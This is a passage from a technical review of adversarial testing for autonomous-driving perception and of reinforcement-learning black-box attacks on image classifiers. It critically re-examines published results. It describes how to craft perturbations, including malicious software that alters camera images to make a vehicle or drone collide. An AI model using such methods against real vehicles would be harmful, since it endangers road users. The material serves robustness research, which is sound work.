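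Errors can also build up in a closed loop. If a network that steers from camera images turns slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from nearer the edge. That view may be rare in the training data, so the next steering command may be worse. This doesn't happen in a test on recorded images, where the next image is from the middle of the lane regardless of the steering command.

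Computing every LiDAR scan from scratch in a simulator takes a lot of processing, so several of the studies let only part of the scene react.

### Altering the traffic around the car

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for movements of nearby vehicles that make a driving system plan a path that leads to a collision, and each query in the search has four steps.

1. Alter the acceleration and steering of a nearby vehicle, within limits that a real vehicle could follow.
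2. Edit the recorded LiDAR scans to match. The program deletes the vehicle's points, fills the gap with simulated background, adds points at the new position and removes those that the vehicle would now hide.
3. Give the driving system one second of these scans and record its plan for the next five seconds.
4. Score the plan for danger, and use the score to choose the next alteration.

The altered vehicle must not hit anyone else or cross the human driver's recorded path. A safe path therefore always exists, which rules out the unavoidable collisions that Corso and colleagues found in stress testing.

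The team tested four driving systems on 409 recordings, chosen because the car interacted closely with other traffic. A system failed if it planned a path that hit another road user within five seconds. One system, IL (imitation learning), learned to copy human drivers directly. The other three also produce detections or a map of occupied space, which they use for planning.

| System | Collisions within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, altered | Within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, altered |
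|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% | 8.9% | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 2.6% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 1.3% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average collision rate within five seconds rose about 2.4-fold, from 13.9% to 32.8%. The paper's figure of "over 200% more" would mean at least a threefold rise. These rates don't measure how often a car would crash on the road, because the systems made one plan and never revised it. Between 65 and 88% of the collisions in altered traffic came after the third second, by which time a car receiving ten scans per second would have had at least 30 new ones and could have braked.

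The results also don't show how many collisions began with a perception error. NMP and PLT lost similar amounts of detection precision in the altered scenes (9.0 and 8.3 points out of 100), but NMP's collision rate rose by 27.7 percentage points and PLT's by 19.5. When Wang and colleagues altered five vehicles instead of one, P3's score for predicting occupied space five seconds ahead fell from 45.9 to 30.5, but its collision rate also fell, from 32.0% to 26.9%. They suspect the collision rate fell because feasible paths for so many vehicles are hard to find. Giving PLT's planner the true positions of all vehicles in the same scenes would separate perception errors from planning errors.

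AdvSim searches a small space, because a few accelerations and steering changes describe each attempt. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next attempt, raised P3's collision rate to 28.5% with 75 queries. A genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600 queries, and SimBA's random steps reached 14.7% with 100. The failures were fairly specific to each system. P3 collided in 6.8% of scenes with traffic altered to make IL fail, a lower rate than in the original recordings.

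Retraining P3 on altered scenes cut its collision rate in those scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. Extra training on difficult real recordings alone cut the rate to 21.1%, so most of the reduction didn't require the search.

### Nearly perfect detections that cause a collision

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, isolated the effect of perception by leaving out the sensors. They took the true positions of all vehicles in the simulator CARLA, inserted errors and passed the result to a tracker and a planner. They searched for errors that caused a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible. This is similar to searching for the smallest perturbation, except that a standard benchmark score replaces the count of points or pixels.

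The method starts from a gross perception failure and repairs it. The planner tolerates small errors, so a random search that started from perfect perception would find nothing to guide its next steps.

1. Hide one vehicle for the entire drive. If the car then collides, keep that vehicle as a target.
2. Shorten the gap by bisection, first moving its start later and then its end earlier, for as long as the collision still happens.
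3. Pick a random stretch of the gap and restore the detections there, with small random errors in position and heading.
4. If the score improves, run the drive again. Keep the change if the car still collides.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

A drive with 200 time steps has 20,100 possible gaps, but bisection halves the range each time, so it needs only about eight simulated drives for each end. It assumes that a longer gap is never safer than a shorter one.

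The score was based on the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, heading and other properties. A perfect result is 1. Sadeghi and colleagues also used a version that penalises the longest gap in detection, because a tracker can bridge short ones. The table shows results for that version.

| Manoeuvre | Missed detections, shortest single gap | Missed detections after random search | Average position error | Final score |
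|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 55 cm | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 5 cm | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 21 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 14 cm | 0.98 |
| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 12 cm | 0.97 |

In the left turn, the car collided after a single missed detection and an average position error of 12 cm. Most of the drives scored higher than the best score of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, on the nuScenes validation scenes.

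Much of this is due to timing, because the errors cluster when the two vehicles are close and an average over the whole drive dilutes them. Some of the attacks also mislead the tracker by shifting the boxes gradually. If there are ten scans per second and each box is 5 cm further to the side than the last, the tracker infers a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s. A planner that plans three seconds ahead then predicts that the vehicle will be 1.5 m from its true position, even though no single box was far off.

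Sadeghi and colleagues give no collision rate, since every attack they report is a collision by construction. They trained a statistical model on BEVFusion's errors, and the attacks ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles for likelihood under it. But as in the search for likely rain, this doesn't show how often such failures would occur. When they added random errors to the attacks, the share that still caused a failure fell quickly while their likelihood scores stayed high. Each failure therefore occupies a small region among all possible errors, but there may be many such regions, and nobody has added up their probabilities.

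Random testing had found none of them. Before the search, the team had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 drives per scenario with errors drawn from the model. Such a test can't rule out rare failures, because a system that crashes in 3% of drives would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

The simulation was only partly closed-loop. The car replanned as it moved, but the other vehicles followed their original paths and never braked to avoid it. Sadeghi and colleagues saw little difference from a full simulation in these scenarios, where the vehicles interact little.

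### Errors within a sensor's own specification

An attacker or heavy rain isn't needed to disturb a scan, because every LiDAR makes small errors in normal operation. Pham, Yang and Yang (2025), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, built a tool called SORBET that applies such errors at random, without a search. They took the sizes from sensor manuals and from measurements of how an object's colour affects its echo:

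- shifts of up to 2 cm per point, across the whole scan or only on objects,
- shifts that grow with distance, from 2.5 cm to 8 cm,
- the loss of one point in 10,000,
- the loss of 60% of an object's points, roughly the effect of painting a white car black, or a corresponding gain.

They tested five detectors on 3,769 KITTI scans. The table gives the results for normally distributed shifts of up to 2 cm across the whole scan and for the loss of 60% of each object's points.

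| Detector | Objects whose box moved over 10 cm, 2 cm shifts | Change in number detected, 2 cm shifts | Change in number detected, 60% of points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 4.5% | 6.1% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 19.1% | 13.9% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 7.4% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| TED | 1.6% | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo | 16.0% | 6.4% | 20.1% |

According to the abstract, losing two points is enough to lower detection performance. The experiment removed one point in 10,000, which is ten to twelve points from a whole KITTI scan or a single point from an object. For PointRCNN and Apollo, this moved up to 12.5% of the boxes by more than 10 cm and changed the number of detections by up to 2.5%. Pham and colleagues explain that these two detectors combine the confidence of all the points in a region, so losing one point can push the total below the threshold.

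Part of the effect may come from PointRCNN itself, whose output differs by up to seven objects between runs on the same unchanged scan. The team averaged five runs to reduce this variation, but a box that moves after the scan loses a point might have moved anyway. The test with uniformly distributed shifts may not have worked as intended. Shifts of up to 2 cm on every point left TED's number of detections unchanged at 13,064 and moved no box by more than 10 cm, whereas normally distributed shifts with the same limit had an effect.

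To follow the errors further, the team measured how far the boxes moved and applied typical and extreme shifts to the past positions of vehicles. They then ran two path predictors, Trajectron++ on 150 nuScenes scenes and Apollo's own predictor in a simulator. They treated a sideways error above 93.5 cm as likely to affect planning, because a car of average width in the middle of its lane would then cross the lane line.

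On average, the predicted paths moved by less than 16 cm for Trajectron++ and less than 30 cm for Apollo. The worst 1% of shifts were much larger. One of Trajectron++'s predictions placed a car on the pavement, 8.6 m from the original endpoint, but the sideways error applied to the car's past positions was itself an extreme outlier, at 5.9 m. Losing a single frame led to a deviation of 9.8 m. In that test, the program replaced the missing position with the previous one, so a moving car seemed to stop for a moment. A tracker would have moved the car forward at its last known speed, so the figure probably overstates the harm done by one lost frame.

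The paper also reports that errors grew by a factor of up to 25.6 in Apollo. That factor is the ratio of a final sideways error of 77 cm to a sideways shift of 3 cm. The program had also moved the same car 9 cm in the other horizontal direction, so the error was about eight times the total shift. An error of 77 cm is below the team's threshold for leaving the lane.

In the simulator, Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, then continued on its original path. The study didn't count these stops or measure collisions.

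### A correct detection that arrives too late

A detector can also fail by being slow. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Apollo and Autoware. Apollo needed 116 milliseconds on average to find the objects in a nuScenes scan, but a new scan arrives every 50 milliseconds. When Apollo finishes one scan, it takes the newest and discards any in between, so it never processed 52.7% of the scans.

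Adding a camera doesn't help with this problem in Apollo, because the fusion step waits for the LiDAR result before it adds the camera's, even though finding objects in a camera image took only 8 milliseconds. Autoware requires both sensors to agree, so in both systems the car gains little from a working camera because the software can't act on it alone. Fusing the two inputs inside one network doesn't guarantee safety either, since the collisions reported by Sadeghi and colleagues came from errors that such a detector could plausibly make.

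ADPerf is designed to slow the detector further by making it propose more boxes. Non-maximum suppression may have to compare every pair of boxes, so its running time can grow with the square of their number. The tool makes a single fixed change to each scan instead of searching step by step. It adds up to 670 points beside existing objects, places copies of objects about 3 m away, or moves objects closer together.

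| Change to the scan | PointPillars, average delay | CenterPoint, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Points beside objects | up to 6.2 ms longer | up to 3.9 ms longer |
| Copies of objects | 0.4 ms shorter | 11.5 ms longer |

These delays are small and had little effect on predicted paths. The final position predicted by Trajectron++ changed by at most 3 cm with CenterPoint and 34 cm with PointPillars. Pham and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the fact that the detector never missed an object for more than two scans in a row. They filled each gap by repeating the object's last position, so the effect with a tracker may be even smaller.

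In one simulated drive, Autoware had to travel 60 m and change lane, which took 30 seconds in the original traffic. After ADPerf added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the car stopped and never moved again, even when the lane change was safe. The share of scans that took longer than 100 milliseconds to process had risen from 13.8% to 23%. According to the team's analysis, the tracker deleted objects that had gone undetected for more than a second. When these objects reappeared, they had no history, so their predicted paths were poor and the car had to keep replanning.

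This is a closed-loop failure, but its cause is less certain than the analysis suggests. At ten scans per second, an object has to be missing from about ten scans in a row before the tracker deletes it. If 23% of scans were lost independently, the chance of losing any given ten in a row would be about four in ten million. So either the slow scans came in long clusters, or the detector also missed the objects in scans it did process. The four new vehicles also made the lane change itself harder. Repeating the drive with the same vehicles and a faster computer would show whether the delay caused the failure. The team reports similar outcomes in other scenarios but no failure rate.

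### Camera images in a closed loop

Closed-loop tests are more common for cameras, because a program can alter each simulated image just before the driving network receives it. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier research and tested 32. They excluded one because it took too long to compute, and the others because they made the road unrecognisable or otherwise produced invalid driving images. They applied each of the 32 at five strengths, up to the point where a person could barely understand the scene.

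The component test used SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel as road, vehicle or another class. The score was the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, which was 0.66 on unaltered images. In the system test, DAVE-2, a network that steers and sets the speed directly from the image, drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each perturbation lasted for the whole drive. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, DAVE-2 completed every road.

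| Perturbation | SegFormer's overlap | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two regions of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
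| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

The published success rates imply that about 26% of all perturbed drives failed in Udacity and 15% in Donkey Car. The disturbances were lasting and often severe, so these rates don't contradict the finding that cars usually survive a brief error.

The component test did not predict the results of the system test well. Impulse noise damaged SegFormer's output more than almost anything else but hardly affected driving, while snow barely changed the labels but made 70% of the Udacity drives fail. However, DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's labels, so the comparison shows only that the two networks have different weaknesses. Labelling errors could still cause driving errors in a car that relies on the labels. The two versions of DAVE-2, each trained in its own simulator, also responded differently to snow and contrast.

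Further training on perturbed images made DAVE-2 more reliable in simulated weather it had not been trained on. On a set of harder roads, its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather. The extra training used new roads as well as new perturbations, so some of the improvement may come from more varied roads.

In Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2025), in *PerturbationDrive*, the same team turned this collection into a search tool. It adds raindrops that slide down the lens and snowflakes that persist from one image to the next, so the disturbance no longer starts afresh with every frame. It can also restrict a change to the pixels that matter most to the network. A mask M, with values between 0 and 1, combines the original image I with the altered image Î:

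new image = M × Î + (1 − M) × I.

Pixels with a mask value of 1 take the altered colour, and those with a value of 0 stay unchanged. By default, the mask comes from Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals.

The search is evolutionary. Each candidate consists of a road, a kind of perturbation and a strength, and its score can reflect how close the car came to failure. An evolutionary search works better if neighbouring values have similar effects, but kinds of perturbation have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked the kinds by how often each had made DAVE-2 fail in 2,450 earlier test scenarios. They report no failure rates for the new search. The ranking may be a poor guide for other networks, since snow was among the most harmful perturbations for DAVE-2 in one simulator and among the mildest in the other.

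## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, up to 2026

PerturbationDrive's ranking uses some information from past tests in new ones, but most earlier searches start over each time. LiDAttack, for example, starts from random points for every target, even if it has already hidden many similar ones. Reinforcement learning can retain more information because it produces a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state, usually implemented as a neural network. A policy that has learned to fool a model might need only a few queries to fool it again on a new input.

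The term "reinforcement-learning attack" covers two designs. RLAB and QTRL train one policy on many images and then apply it to new ones. RIBA trains a new learner for each image and discards it after the first success. DBAR comes in both forms. All four were tested on image classifiers, not on detectors or driving software.

### One policy for many images

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The state consists of the current image, its true class and the classifier's probabilities. An action changes five colour values by at most 0.05 each. The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the true class's probability. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the rewards are 0.41 and 0.69. They add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 0.9/0.3, so without discounting the total depends only on the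 probabilities at the start and end of the run. The program undoes any change that doesn't lower the true class's probability, and a run ends when the predicted class changes or the steps run out.

The undo rule accounts for much of the attack's performance, since even an untrained policy that proposes random changes and keeps the useful ones is a random search, much like SimBA. Over 1,200 training updates, the success rate rose by at most 13.2% and the average number of queries fell by at most 16.9%. On images that Domico and colleagues had held back, the trained policy produced up to 17% more adversarial examples than established black-box attacks, with 31% fewer queries.

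*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Babu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLAB, which adds and removes Gaussian noise in squares of 2 × 2 pixels.

- **State:** the squares ranked by how much noise there would lower the true class's probability, a similar ranking for removing noise, the class probabilities, and the L2 distances of the last four steps.
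- **Action:** a number N from 1 to 8. RLAB adds noise to the top N + 1 squares on one list and clears it from the top N on the other.
- **Reward:** the fall in the true class's probability divided by the increase in L2 distance.

The policy therefore sets only the number of squares to change, which are then selected by the ranking. The published results don't include a version with a fixed N, which would show how much the learning contributes. The reward is also odd when clearing noise reduces the distance. A fall of 0.02 in probability gives a reward of 2 if the distance grows by 0.01 and −2 if it shrinks by 0.01, although the second result is better. The paper doesn't explain how RLAB handles this case.

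Sarkar and colleagues present RLAB as an alternative to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks several moves ahead. RLAB evaluates only one level of moves at a time because it can later remove noise that turned out to be useless. This saves computation, but undoing a move can't fully replace looking ahead. Two squares may matter only in combination, like points A and B in the six-point PointNet example, and a ranking based on testing squares one at a time would put both near the bottom.

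On ImageNet, RLAB averaged 169 queries against ResNet-50, compared with 401 for Square Attack. The averages were 132 and 352 against Inception-v3, and 98 and 142 against VGG-16. These are reductions of 58%, 62% and 31%, although the paper's abstract gives 42%, 32% and 31%.

RLAB's reported query counts are hard to reconcile with its method. A CIFAR-10 image contains 256 squares of 2 × 2 pixels, so testing each one once takes 256 queries, yet the reported average is 60. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image contains 12,544 squares. Either the published counts leave out the queries used to rank the squares, or RLAB tests many squares at once in a way that the paper doesn't describe. Until that is clear, the comparison with Square Attack is unreliable.

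Ma and Feng (2025) report even fewer queries for QTRL, the method in *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from that list. The list is the state. Each action raises or lowers one number by a fixed step, or leaves it unchanged, and the decoder turns the new list back into an image for the classifier.

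In the first of two training phases, the reward is how far the highest wrong-class probability rises above its previous best in the run, plus a bonus for changing the predicted class. The second phase adds the image's structural similarity to the original, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and a penalty if the similarity falls too low. The attacker trains further on images where its attack failed.

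On CIFAR-10, QTRL succeeded on about 99% of images with an average of 4.70 queries for one classifier and 6.03 for another, though a different table in the same paper gives 4.65 and 4.25. Ma and Feng took the figures for competing attacks from other papers. Many of those attacks keep their changes within a norm bound, while the images QTRL changed had a similarity of only 0.74 to 0.77 to the originals.

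Compression may also cause some of the errors. The classifier receives a reconstruction that differs from the original even before the policy acts, and the results don't show how often it misclassifies unaltered reconstructions. More than 98% of QTRL's examples also fooled a classifier that the policy had not attacked, which could be because blurring in the reconstructions causes errors in both classifiers. Testing both on unaltered reconstructions would show whether it does.

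### When training pays for itself

A trained policy saves queries on each new image but uses many during training. Ma and Feng give a formula for the number of images at which the two balance:

N* = training cost / (cost per query × (queries per image for search − queries per image for the policy)).

Suppose training takes 100,000 queries, and the trained policy then needs 20 queries per image while a search needs 67. The policy saves 47 queries per image, so it must attack about 2,130 images to offset the queries used in training.

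| Images attacked | Queries with search | Queries with a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,700 | 102,000 |
| 2,130 | 142,710 | 142,600 |
| 10,000 | 670,000 | 300,000 |

If the policy fails on one image in five and the attacker then runs the search on those images, the average rises from 20 to 33.4 queries per image, and the break-even point rises to about 2,980 images.

The papers on RLAB and QTRL don't report how many queries training took, but RLAB's total can be roughly estimated. Sarkar and colleagues trained it on 80% of ImageNet's validation set, or 40,000 images. At the final rate of 169 queries per image, one pass through them would take about 6.8 million queries. RLAB uses 232 fewer queries per image than Square Attack, so it would have to attack about 29,000 images to make up for the queries used in training.

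When and where an attacker makes the training queries matters, as well as the total number. Domico and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread the queries over a long period to avoid notice, or train on a substitute model, and then attack quickly. A tester who owns a copy of the model pays only for computing time. The attacker and the tester may both have to train again when the developer updates the model.

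### A distribution of perturbations

DBAR works with less information than RLAB or QTRL, since it sees only the predicted class, without any probabilities. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that outputs a normal distribution for every value in the image. The image is the state, and an action is a complete perturbation η drawn from these distributions. The reward is

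+1/‖η‖∞ if the predicted class changes, and −1/‖η‖∞ if it doesn't.

A successful perturbation receives a reward of 25 if its largest change is 0.04, and 50 if its largest change is 0.02. Failed perturbations of the same sizes receive −25 and −50. These rewards therefore favor enlarging perturbations that fail and shrinking those that succeed.

In its context-free form, DBAR learns a distribution for one image at a time. Huang and colleagues allowed it 20,000 queries per image and counted an attack as successful only if it changed no value in the image by more than 0.04. Against a VGG11 classifier on CIFAR-10, DBAR succeeded on 84% of images, compared with 78% for HopSkipJump, which estimates gradients from class labels. Against VGG11 on STL10, another image collection, HopSkipJump succeeded on 90% of images and DBAR on 78%.

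The context-aware form trains one network on many images. The trained network can then perturb a new image without any queries, and about 50% of these perturbations worked on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The success rate fell slightly during training because the policy can increase its average reward by making smaller changes, even if more of them fail. For perturbations of size s that succeed with probability p, the average reward is (2p − 1)/s. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time at size 0.1 averages 6, while one that succeeds 60% of the time at size 0.03 averages 6.7. Huang and colleagues suggest giving success more weight in the reward.

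### RIBA, step by step

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) argue that training a policy in advance departs from the usual aim of a black-box attack, which is to perturb each image separately with as few queries as possible. Their method, RIBA, simplifies soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which an actor proposes actions and a critic predicts their rewards.

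The state is the image x. The action δ contains one number for every colour value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. RIBA turns it into a new image:

x′ = clip(x + ε tanh δ, 0, 1).

The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so no colour value can move by more than ε. The reward is the logarithm of the highest wrong-class probability minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. It is −2.9 if these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9, and it is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake.

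1. Query the classifier with five random perturbations and store each one with its reward.
2. Draw a perturbation from the actor and query the classifier. Stop if the predicted class changes.
3. Otherwise, store the perturbation and its reward.
4. Update the critic 40 times on stored examples, so that its predictions move closer to the true rewards.
5. Update the actor 120 times, so that it proposes perturbations for which the critic predicts higher rewards.
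6. Return to step 2, and give up after 10,000 queries.

Steps 4 and 5 need no queries. An attack that succeeds on its fiftieth query has by then updated the critic about 1,800 times and the actor about 5,300 times.

RIBA's actor is only a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 values, and its critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units. RIBA can't get gradients from the classifier, but it can compute the critic's and use them to estimate how to change all 3,072 values at once. The actor's training also rewards entropy, a measure of how varied its proposals are, so that it doesn't settle too early on one perturbation.

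### One step and one state

Each RIBA episode has a single step and the state never changes, so no action affects a later state and no reward is delayed. This makes the MDP a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, here all the perturbations within the norm bound. Krone and colleagues therefore removed the state from the actor and the critic, and dropped the extra networks that soft actor-critic uses to estimate future rewards. The context-aware DBAR is also a bandit problem, because its next image is drawn at random regardless of the learner's action.

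Even the term "bandit" overstates RIBA's task, which is just to optimise an unknown function. In a bandit problem, a gambler wants a high total payout from machines with random results. RIBA needs only one success, and an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same image.

RIBA stores every attempt and fits a model to all of them, whereas the random searches SimBA and Square Attack keep only the best image so far and discard rejected changes. In this respect, RIBA resembles the Bayesian optimisation in AdvSim. Krone and colleagues compared RIBA's query counts only with those of the two random searches, so their results do not show whether the actor and critic have an advantage over other model-based methods.

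### Where RIBA won and lost

The CIFAR-10 test used 9,498 images and a limit of 8/255 on each change. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images and a limit of 0.05. The averages and medians cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: median | Average | ImageNet, Inception-v3: median | Average | ImageNet, ViT-B/16: median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 116 | 233 | 1,021 | 1,567 | 690 | 1,154 |
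| Square Attack | 67 | 147 | 31 | 221 | 102 | 204 |
| RIBA | 50 | 107 | 66 | 239 | 79 | 311 |

RIBA and Square Attack succeeded on at least 99% of images in every test. SimBA managed 80 to 85% on ImageNet.

RIBA won clearly only on CIFAR-10. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed less than half as many queries as RIBA for a typical image. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's starting pattern of stripes, which suits convolutional networks such as Inception-v3. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, RIBA's median query count was lower than Square Attack's, but its average was 52% higher.

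They also conclude that RIBA is better on difficult images. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. The ViT-B/16 results contradict this conclusion. RIBA had a lower median there but a much higher average, which means that it spent far more queries on its difficult cases. Square Attack failed on one image in a thousand, but that can't explain the gap, because even 10,000 extra queries on that image would add only about 10 to its average.

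Two choices complicate the comparison. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the same CIFAR-10 classifier where it most clearly outperformed the rival attacks, but they ran those attacks with their suggested settings. On ImageNet, RIBA computed each perturbation at 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it, so it searched over 3,072 values instead of the 268,203 in an Inception-v3 input. A random search restricted to the same coarse perturbations would show how much of RIBA's performance comes from learning.

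The paper changed some of the settings one at a time on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Without the logarithm in the reward, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579. The logarithm magnifies early progress, since a rise in a wrong class's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 barely changes the difference between the probabilities but adds 0.69 to the reward. The average rose to 306 when the actor was required to show far less variety than under the tuned setting. Repeated training mattered much less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Cutting the actor's updates from 120 to 20 per query raised the average only to 120.

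RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images against an adversarially trained classifier, the same number as PGD, a white-box attack that repeats small gradient steps. This shows that adversarial training also protects against a learned attack.

RIBA can also test several perturbations at once. With batches of eight, it called the classifier an average of 24 times instead of 107, but those calls processed about 192 images in total. This saves time for a tester whose hardware processes batches quickly, but costs more for an attacker who pays per image. The paper describes this ability as unique to RIBA, although a genetic algorithm can also evaluate a whole generation at once.

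### Tree search and deep learning at a crossing

Reinforcement learning is better justified in a simulated drive, because each disturbance changes what happens next. Koren and colleagues compared MCTS with deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy with a neural network, in their three pedestrian-crossing scenarios. They counted the simulator steps each method took. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

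| Scenario | Steps, MCTS | Steps, deep learning | Reward, MCTS | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting nearer the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting further away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The paper states that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps, which is true in two scenarios, but it needed 43% in the third.

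The figures for MCTS also represent 100 runs, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average run by 100, the number they considered necessary for confidence in the result. A single run took 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps in the three scenarios. Counting only a single run, MCTS still needed 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep learning in two scenarios, but deep learning needed 43 times as many as MCTS where the pedestrian started further away. However, the collisions MCTS found were less likely, and its step count stops at the first collision.

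The neural network also had more information and finer control than MCTS. It received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, while MCTS had only the random seeds it had used. The network could reduce each disturbance separately, but each MCTS seed set all pedestrian movements and measurement errors together, so MCTS couldn't remove harmless sensor noise, which lowered its reward. With that noise set to zero, its rewards improved to −71, −15 and −104 but stayed below the network's. Giving MCTS the same information and direct control would separate the effect of learning from these advantages.

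### An attacker that chooses when to act

*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) places a learned attacker in a moving vehicle's camera system. The attacker is malicious software that can alter each image before the object detector receives it. The vehicle follows an object by keeping the detector's bounding box centred and at a suitable size.

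Its recurrent network summarises the images so far, and the reinforcement-learning policy uses this summary to choose the position and size of a false box (four numbers). A generator network then produces a perturbation that should make the detector report this box and no others. The policy's reward depends on the vehicle's movement, such as its distance from the object it should follow.

Reinforcement learning selects the false box, but a separate component, trained by ordinary error prediction, decides when to attack. It predicts the generator's error for the chosen box and for an average box, and attacks if the chosen box has the lower predicted error and so should be easier to fake. (The printed algorithm reverses this rule.)

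The team tested the attacker in four simulated environments, with 50 drives or flights for each version. The collision rates were as follows.

| Environment | No attack | Attack on every image | Attack at chosen times | Share of images attacked at chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaching a car | 0% | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Cars and trucks | 0% | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| Following a car | 0% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
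| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Choosing when to attack made the attack less conspicuous but also less effective in the first two environments. In traffic, where the vehicle used a multi-object tracker, the collision rates of 10% and 6% amount to five and three collisions, too few to show a difference. But the attacker still pulled the vehicle away from the car it was following, which was the attacker's actual goal there.

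A trained attacker's main advantage over searching each image from scratch is speed. The iterative attack that Yoon and colleagues used for comparison took about a second per perturbation, too slow for a control loop, while their trained generator needs a single pass. They also trained the attacker for ten minutes against a small indoor drone that was following a bottle, and the drone crashed. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but one crash is not enough to tell how reliably it works.

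The attack isn't fully black-box, because the generator was trained using gradients from YOLOv5, the same detector the attacked vehicle used. Testing the attack on a vehicle with a different detector would show whether the perturbations transfer.

### When the target is itself a trained agent

Attacking an agent trained by reinforcement learning is a different problem from using reinforcement learning to train an attacker. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that control simulated robots from camera images. A classifier has a correct answer for every image, but an agent may recover from one bad action or fail much later because of it. SEBA therefore tries to minimise the agent's total reward over a whole run.

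SEBA trains a critic to predict the agent's future reward when its images are perturbed. Unlike RIBA's critic, this one has to account for delayed effects. A generator then learns to produce small perturbations that lower the predicted reward, while another network checks that the images still look normal. A learned model of the environment supplies additional simulated experience.

With pixel changes of at most 8/255, SEBA reduced the average reward in a running task from 859 to 1.6, while Square Attack reduced it to 183. In a reaching task, SEBA cut the reward to 0.3, while Square Attack left it almost unchanged at 871. An attack that changes the robot's response to each image can evidently still leave it able to finish its task.

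Training SEBA took 800,000 queries to the agent and 160,000 steps in the environment. SEBA then needs no queries during an attack, compared with 202 per image for Square Attack and 400 for SimBA. Square Attack would use as many queries as SEBA's training after about 4,000 images, or less than seven minutes at ten images per second.

SEBA generates its perturbations by following the critic's gradients, not with a policy that learns by trial and error. OPTIMAL, an earlier black-box attacker that did learn that way, used four million queries and reduced the running task's reward only to 272. It had to choose 21,168 pixel values at every step, a difficulty that RLAB, QTRL and the camera attacker avoid by giving the policy far fewer choices.

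SEBA has to observe the environment's rewards during training. For a car, the attacker would need a substitute reward, such as distance from the lane's centre, and a simulator to measure it in.

### What separates a tree from a policy

Koren and colleagues count both MCTS and deep learning as reinforcement learning, and Delecki and colleagues use the same term for PAST. But PAST plans by tree search and learns nothing that it can apply to the next scene. PAST and the learned attackers all model the attack as an MDP or something close to it, with a reward tied to failure, and most treat the target as a black box.

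| Method | What it keeps for new inputs | Do actions affect later states? | Queries on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS pixel game | Nothing | Yes | A new search |
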